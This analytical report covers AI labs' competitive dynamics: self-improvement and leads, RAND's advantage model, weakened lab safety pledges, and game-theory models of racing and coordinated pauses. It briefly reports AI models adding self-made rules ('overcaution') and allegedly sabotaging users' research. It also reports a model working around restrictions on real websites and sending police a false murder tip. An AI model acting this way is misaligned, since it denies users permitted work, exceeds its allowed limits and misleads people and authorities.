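Parker Whitfill, who has studied whether AI labour can replace compute, doubts that self-improvement would secure a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If it sells access to GPT-8, a rival can use that model to build its own equivalent of GPT-9. The rival would have as good an AI researcher as OpenAI has, without having paid for the earlier steps.

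A rival that uses GPT-8 for research gets help finding something better, whereas distillation, which means training on GPT-8's answers, produces a weaker copy. The leader could forbid customers from using GPT-8 to develop competing models, but it might struggle to tell whether a customer's code will go into one.

The leader has other defences. It could sell a weaker version, offer narrow products instead of a general agent, or limit how much outsiders can use its best model. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors cannot train on it. The most complete defence is to keep the best model inside the company, though someone could still steal it. Whatever the leader does, a small rival might be unable to afford the chips needed to run millions of automated researchers.

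Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest if the leader sells its best model soon after building it. If the leader waits three months, rivals start from a model that is three months old. In the two-lab example, that delay would matter little at first but a great deal once the leader's pace had risen tenfold.

### Whether labs would keep their best models to themselves

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had worked at one before, and most of the others were academics. The interviewers asked what labs would do with systems that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

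The paper's abstract and results section give different counts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The results section covers only the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected labs to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more nuanced answers. The abstract's broader wording may include people who expected labs to hold back some models and sell others. But adding all six nuanced answers to the ten gives only 16, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure, 10 of 20, is safer to use.

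The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. Selling a model that speeds up AI research would also speed up rivals' research. People in 10 interviews mentioned limited compute, since chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, people raised the danger that outsiders would copy or misuse the model. A PhD student expected labs to keep their largest models for themselves and sell smaller ones distilled from them.

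People who expected public release mostly pointed to money, which also came up in 10 interviews. Labs depend on investors who want growing revenue, and a lab that holds back its best model may lose customers to one that does not. A startup founder said labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and thought people overrated the chance of secrecy. Some also argued that customers in other industries know how to use AI in ways that a lab would never think of. In three interviews, people doubted that secrecy would work, because staff change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries.

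The sample limits what these numbers can show. The researchers invited 182 people, and many of the 25 who took part had already published on self-improving AI or came through personal recommendations. Claude sorted the answers into the categories used for the deployment figures. The interviews took place before the rapid progress of 2026, and they are more useful for identifying pressures on the labs than for forecasting.

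In late 2026, labs respond to both sets of pressures at once. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem was internal to Anthropic, while the company sold other models to the public. The delay between internal use and release matters more to the race than whether a lab eventually releases the model. A lab that always sells a model six months after it starts using it can satisfy customers while denying rivals the current version. But every chip it uses for research instead of serving customers reduces the revenue it needs to buy more chips.

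### RAND's model of a lasting advantage

Earlier technological leads usually faded because knowledge spread, rivals imitated the leader, and investment helped them catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma asks when these forces would be too slow to erode a lead in AGI. In the report, "leader" and "follower" mean countries or groups of countries, and AGI can replace human labour completely.

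The model tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z) and in hardware. Leaving out the initial head start, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, the first two gaps change as follows:

rate of change of x = a x + b z

rate of change of z = c x + d z

The number a is negative if better technology leaks or the follower catches up, and positive if the leader's better AI helps it improve AI even faster, as in an intelligence explosion. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Wide use eventually reaches its limits, so d is always negative.

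If a is large enough, the gap grows on its own. But the leader can also pull away when a is negative, provided that

b × c > a × d

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so without feedback between the two gaps, each would halve in about three and a half years. With b and c at 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the gap grows. With a and d at −0.25, b at 0.05 and c at 0.1, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the gap closes. A country could therefore gain a lasting advantage by using AI more widely and learning from it, without recursive self-improvement.

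If hardware is scarce, another feedback loop can take over, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns from that use. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the lead if the follower can't afford enough chips.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The gap closed in 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

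These percentages are not the odds of each outcome, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the parameter *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs included self-reinforcing technology from the start. Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Only about 5 percent of the remaining runs reached a 100-fold gap. Under the model's assumptions, the alternative routes to dominance are therefore possible but rare, and the result depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

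The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap lasted. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs with a two-year head start, and only slightly more often with a three-month one. When capital adjusted quickly, however, a longer head start raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent.

The simulations also tested late responses. When the strongest package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware began only after the leader was five times as rich, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the relevant runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Earlier action worked better, though waiting would give governments more evidence about which kind of lead they faced.

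The model's estimates of how fast knowledge spreads come from older technologies. At the fastest rate Sytsma allowed, a technology lead takes 2.3 years to halve. In the two-lab example, that would be too slow to keep the gap from growing, even at the start. AI labs have recently copied some major advances within months, so the model may overstate how long leads last. The model also fits two rival economies better than two American labs, which share suppliers, customers and a job market.

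### From better AI to power

A lab with the best AI researcher also needs enough chips to serve customers before it can dominate a market. A rival's model may be good enough for most jobs and much cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese labs may compete on price instead of capability, in which case they could keep many customers without catching up. Even in Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap.

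Such a gap would bring great economic power. If the leader spent a tenth of its annual income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income. But Sytsma stresses that economic dominance is different from the ability to coerce others, which also depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices. A much poorer country with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack, unless the leader can build defences it trusts before its rival responds.

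A company faces another obstacle because it has no army or territory. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, people expected governments to step in before a lab could keep such powerful systems to itself. One researcher at a frontier lab said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." Others expected more gradual steps, such as mandatory testing and government access. A lab that wanted political power would have to win the government's support, gain influence over it or act before officials understood what it had built. In six interviews, people worried about power being concentrated in this way, and one former lab researcher thought the first to automate AI research could gain permanent control over how AI develops.

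All of this assumes the leader controls its own systems. Sytsma's model leaves out misuse and loss of control, so it does not cover the case where the fastest lab gets ahead by spending less time checking what its AI will do.

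## What developers have done under competition

Since 2024, several labs have loosened safety promises, shortened tests or published reports late, and critics often blame competition. It is a plausible cause but seldom the only one, and the reason a company gives publicly may not be its main one. Anthropic appears most often in this record partly because it wrote down detailed promises and keeps a dated list of changes to them, while a lab that promised little can change course without anyone noticing.

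### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds and the safeguards required for models that passed each one. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. For a model that passed it, Anthropic had to protect the parameters from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. If the security required for a model was not ready, Anthropic would "pause training" of any new model that became as capable until it was.

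That promise ended on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and of the recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
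|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses an exception and lowers its own requirements | No promise to delay, but it "would strongly consider pausing" |

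A footnote in the older policy set out the exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The original promise was therefore less absolute than some accounts suggest. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described it in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as a promise to stop building AI that the company could not keep safe.

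Even so, the default changed, because Anthropic used to have to pause unless it invoked the exception, and now it may continue if a close rival is careless. It must still explain in its public risk reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If industry-wide risk is high and its justification relies partly on the dangers other developers pose anyway, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic will probably have close rivals most of the time, since the top American labs are at most about two months apart. The two remaining promises also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors' models and safeguards, which competitors have reasons to hide.

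Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

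Critics saw the change as a retreat for commercial reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms.

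The evidence that rivalry mattered is strong, because Anthropic's argument for changing its policy depends on it. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't achieve the necessary safeguards. Being unable to achieve them alone is a reason to drop that promise only if pausing alone would be worse than continuing. Anthropic says it could be, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and a lab that had stopped could no longer do useful safety research. But it also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected rather than to pressure from a particular rival.

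Other pressures may also have influenced the policy change. Anthropic was in a conflict with the US Department of War in the same period, and the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covered both in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the change.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has also kept revising the threshold at which automated research calls for stronger protection. In February, its working definition was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. It revised this definition in April and again in July. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would not cross the July threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI.

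The stated reason is that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. This is consistent with the growth models, in which AI can do all the research without the pace rising. It also means AI could do nearly all of a lab's research without triggering the warning. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the February definition, though METR may have used a different baseline.

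Anthropic has an incentive to set this threshold high, because crossing it can require an outside review of its risk report and, if the company clearly leads, a delay. But there is no direct evidence that competition shaped the wording. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the disagreements over METR's measurements suggest this is true.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

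In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

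OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can download a model that helps make a weapon, refusing the same request in ChatGPT prevents little harm. It makes less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because releasing another such model adds to the risk of disaster.

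Competition triggers the clause, but the clause's existence doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard. Its weakness is that the minimum it sets depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet that condition with very few, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, as Anthropic rewrote its policy.

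### Less time for tests and later reports

The clearest report of shorter testing is Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025), which said OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said the company had allowed six months for that model. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations can be true, since automated tests save time on known dangers but are less likely to find new ones.

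The same month, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the developer's document describing a model's tests and limits. Google said the release was experimental, and published a card about three weeks after the model came out. The link to competition is fairly direct, because a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. But faster releases don't by themselves explain why the card came after the model.

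Anthropic's changelog records several smaller changes:

- In October 2024 it doubled the interval after which accumulated improvements to a model required a full new assessment, from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.
- In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the parameters. The same month, it had to meet that standard for the first time. It said the dangers in question did not depend on such people stealing a model.
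- In February 2026 it began publishing risk reports every three to six months, with a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.
- In July 2026 it stopped promising to show the unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show it to at least 200 employees.

Each reason is plausible on its own. The timing of the May 2025 change makes it the most suspicious, though a company also learns which parts of a standard are impractical when it first has to meet them.

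Some changes made the rules stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. Overall, it has tightened many of its rules on reporting and review while loosening the promises that could have stopped it from training a model. Competition would produce that pattern, because publishing a report slows a company much less than pausing does. The same pattern would also result if Anthropic had honestly concluded that nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds.

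Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. That is quick at today's pace, but in the earlier example of two labs on an accelerating path, the leader's efficiency eventually doubled every 23 days. At that rate, the analysis could appear after the model had helped to build a better one.

### Targets for automating research

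OpenAI set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026, which it says it has done, and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the goals in October 2025, saying that OpenAI might miss them but that being open about them was in the public interest. The dates give governments some warning, but they may also attract staff and investors, and rivals learn from them how fast they need to move.

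Anthropic has been vaguer in public. In *When AI builds itself*, it labelled the stage at which Claude builds its own successor "20XX?" and wrote that this stage was not inevitable. Its filing for investors was less tentative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "closing the loop" is the core business plan and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

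This is strong evidence that Anthropic believes it is in a race, or wants investors to think so. It is weaker evidence that competition is why the company pursues automated research. A company that expected such research to cure diseases and earn large profits would pursue it even without rivals, though probably with less urgency.

### Models that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because the model was too good at finding security flaws in software, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic instead used it for defence in an effort called Project Glasswing. In the first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them.

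On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable, to the public. Defenders had had about two months' head start by then. Anthropic also made Mythos 5, a version without Fable's strict limits on biology and cybersecurity. Within days, the US government demanded more caution and ordered restrictions on Fable.

Anthropic probably lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview, which is evidence against the idea that labs always release whatever they can. Withholding the model was much less of a setback in the race to automate research, because Anthropic's own researchers were already using it.

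The limits Anthropic placed on AI research are even harder to interpret. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research. When they detected a forbidden task, they could alter the prompt or the model's internal activity without notifying the user. Researchers were furious, and critics called the practice monopolistic. Anthropic apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

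For Fable 5.2, Anthropic instead limited some skills during training, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run fast on chips. This left the model about as good at AI research as the older Opus 5.5. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but some users still accused Claude of sabotaging their work that month. The spokesperson attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task.

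Limiting these skills slows both the spread of automated research and competitors who use Claude, so outsiders can't infer Anthropic's motive from the outcome. The limits would look more like restraint if Anthropic also applied them to the models its own researchers use.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

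Tests without internet access are less realistic and may reveal less about how an agent behaves at work. Competition would push a lab to keep the access, so the decision to remove it is evidence of restraint, though it came after models had caused harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes one case, in which a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July. The police objected that detecting and reporting it had taken two months.

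### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company".

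*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories, who agree on little else, include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' complaint that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.

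The record supports part of this. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and Mowshowitz reads its S-1 filing as showing that self-improvement is central to its plans. Anthropic did tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions such risks only briefly and plays down the danger.

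Anthropic announced the February change in a long post that listed what had gone wrong, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word better fits the July revision of the research threshold, which appears among five changes at the end of a policy document.

The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles Anthropic out because it presents itself as a safety company. The statement doesn't compare the companies, so a reader can accept every charge and still think Anthropic's competitors are worse. Some critics do make the comparison. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true of a relatively careful company if it were also the closest to building something uncontrollable.

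Ten days after the statement appeared, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quoted the company's general answer to such critics. A spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top" and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and remained true to its vision. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Neither answer deals with the central complaint, because a company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still be building something nobody yet knows how to make safe.

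### Investors, customers and changes of mind

Pressure from investors is the obvious alternative explanation. A forum post summarised as *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that fundraising and competitive pressure drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, far more than the $131 billion it had on hand. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

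But investors can't simply give orders, because according to Mowshowitz the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Any pressure investors can apply comes mainly from the founders' need for money to buy compute. The founders want compute so they can stay at the front, so the race is part of the reason they need money.

Anthropic's plans to go public are also weak evidence of its motives, because a desire to please investors could explain both caution and a lack of it. Fudan University notes that some observers connected the company's call for an industry-wide slowdown with those plans, suspecting that a reputation for caution would support its valuation. Critics of the February policy change suspect commercial motives for that move away from caution. Records of what the founders and board discussed before each decision would be better evidence,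 but they aren't public.

Growth may matter as much as ownership. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its early culture. People who join a large company for its products may push less hard for a delay than its first employees did.

Pressure from customers both encourages and discourages responsible development. Their anger over Fable 5 made Anthropic apologise for secret limits, which improved its honesty with users, but it also makes any limit harder to impose. A business that relies on Claude may want it to be safe but will also want the newest version.

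A developer's change of mind is more likely to be sincere if the stated reason predicts something outsiders can check. Anthropic said its thresholds were ambiguous, and METR later found it hard to say whether the company's models had crossed one. The claim that pausing while others continue would make the world less safe is much harder to check, because no leading lab has tried it when it mattered. That claim also suits Anthropic best, which doesn't make it false but means it needs better evidence.

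### Whether a careful lab should stay at the front

Anthropic says it competes because somebody will build powerful AI anyway. It argues that a careful lab at the front can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable, and speak to governments with authority, and that if such a lab stopped, less careful ones would carry on.

Critics answer that an extra competitor speeds up all the others. It attracts money and talent to the field, and rivals learn from its successes what is possible. Chinese labs have trained on Claude's answers. A lab with a reputation for safety may also recruit capable people who would otherwise refuse to work on such systems.

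A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose q is the chance that the careful lab is first to build an extremely powerful system, and g is how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if it wins instead of a careless rival. Let s be the reduction in risk from its research and its influence on other labs, and x the increase from a faster race. Staying at the front reduces the risk if

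q × g + s > x

If q is one third, g is 12 percentage points and s is 1 point (all invented figures), staying is worthwhile as long as the faster race adds less than 5 points of risk. If competition weakens the careful lab's precautions until g is only 3 points, the limit falls to 2 points. A lab therefore has less reason to stay in the race each time it drops a promise to remain competitive.

There is some evidence that one developer's safety policy can influence competitors and governments. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that the ideas informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* agrees that such frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. Governments were asking companies for similar promises in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Labs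 that copied Anthropic's promise to pause may also copy its removal of that promise.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's participation speeds up AI development. The top American labs are so close together that its withdrawal today would probably delay any given capability by only a few months. Its effect since 2021 could be much larger, if its products led competitors to invest more and release sooner. Leaving now wouldn't undo that effect, so it matters more to whether founding the lab was wise than to whether the lab should leave.

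Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best alternative and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems of controlling AI are hard but within reach of its methods. In that case g is large, and it matters a great deal who is ahead. If the problems are well beyond those methods, g is close to zero, and having a careful lab in the lead mainly makes the danger arrive sooner.

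## Why rivals find it hard to slow down together

A lab that races only because its rivals would continue without it might stop if they stopped too. Several leading developers said in 2026 that they wanted AI progress to slow down, but none can yet be sure what the others would do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps explain when this deadlock is unavoidable and what might end it.

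### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

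A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which of them succeeds safely, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

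s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.2 at an enmity of 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 60 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second, even though the follower never overtakes.

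This formula from Armstrong and colleagues describes the best case. At an enmity of 0.5, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 can persist if the follower has cut its precautions far enough, because the leader would then lose by becoming more careful.

The formula partly supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives a country time to be careful. But measures that lengthen a lead may also increase enmity between the rivals. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

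### More teams and more information

The paper's formulas also cover larger races and teams that know less about each other. The table applies them to a race in which dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
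| Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If the range of capabilities is five times as wide and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

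The race is safest when no team knows any team's position, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. When enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for every team to know all positions than for each to know only its own, though the reverse is often true when enmity is high.

These results are a reason to worry about labs publishing precise measures of their progress. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, and real labs would need to know something about each other to make one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

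### Where the model fits real labs badly

The model assumes that every precaution slows a lab down. Some safety work speeds it up, since a lab can't sell an AI that ignores instructions or trust it to run experiments overnight. The model also assumes that any lab can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, as Eli Lifland and his colleagues believe, even a careful winner could cause a disaster.

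The race model also has only one finish line. Real labs release one AI model after another, so they can see what their rivals do and respond, which gives them more chances to cooperate. Armstrong and colleagues mention a gradual race as a possible refinement, along with different levels of enmity between teams.

The race model's most extreme prediction is that two equally capable teams with any enmity at all would take no precautions. The top American labs are at most about two months apart, yet they still test their AI systems, and Anthropic withheld one from general release because of its hacking ability. Laws, customers and the developers' own fear of disaster presumably restrain them too. The race model is therefore more useful for judging which changes would make a race safer than for estimating how dangerous the current one is.

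### When each side would stop if the other did

Many people think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to stop is worthless in this game unless there is a penalty for breaking it, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other side would keep its own.

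In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would rather stop if the other stops, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. The first row below gives their illustrative payoffs for one country. The second row changes one of those payoffs, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

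| | Both stop | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

If the rival stops with probability q, then in the trust dilemma stopping is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so stopping is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could last even if inspections were far from perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of q, so even perfect inspections would not be enough without a penalty.

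Some argue that racing alone would be worth little, for three reasons. A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. And even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could take over their own country.

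People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that this premise is true, but they argue that it makes the race too dangerous to want. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

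### What belief in a winner-takes-all prize does

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which depends on how large the prize looks and how likely the winner is to survive winning it. If a controlled superintelligence is worth V and the chance of disaster is d, racing alone is worth about

(1 − d) V

Suppose again that both governments stopping is worth 10, and that the prize, V, is 20. A government that puts the danger, d, above 50 percent is then in a trust dilemma, and one that puts it lower is in a prisoner's dilemma. If V is 100, racing alone is better than both stopping unless d is above 90 percent. A bigger prize therefore makes cooperation harder unless the danger grows with it.

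Katzke and Futerman think that an advantage in AI would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up, and that fast growth is also when developers are most likely to lose control. This is a good argument against racing, but it persuades only governments that accept both claims. A leader who expects a decisive advantage and dismisses the danger will race, and a more worried rival who knows this can't safely stop.

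Belief in a decisive prize also makes being left behind look worse. In the payoffs above, a country that stops while its rival races gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it gets if both race. That is reasonable if a race would almost certainly ruin both sides. But if being at a rival's mercy is much worse, say −20, stopping is the better choice only if q is above 72 percent. The claim that weak verification would be enough therefore depends heavily on the payoff for stopping alone.

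Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a country decides to build superintelligence out of fear alone. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, but it would hold back if inspections lowered its estimate for China below 10 percent.

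If leads fade quickly, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, both the prize and the fear of missing it shrink.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is how a player in a trust dilemma should behave. But the statement isn't a promise, and it depends on a verification system that doesn't exist yet.

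Anthropic wants well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. The agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic argues that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front.

Slowing down together is harder with many labs than in the two-player game. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all four keep it is only about 66 percent. That is more than enough to justify slowing down under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, but too low if being left behind has a payoff of −20.

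Who benefits from a pause also depends on what triggers it. If every lab pauses on the same day, the leader keeps its lead. If each lab pauses when it reaches the same capability, the leader stops first, and a lab two months behind would catch up during a two-month pause. A leader that believes winning the race would be decisive therefore has good reason to prefer a common date, which its rivals have good reason to refuse.

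### What inspectors can detect

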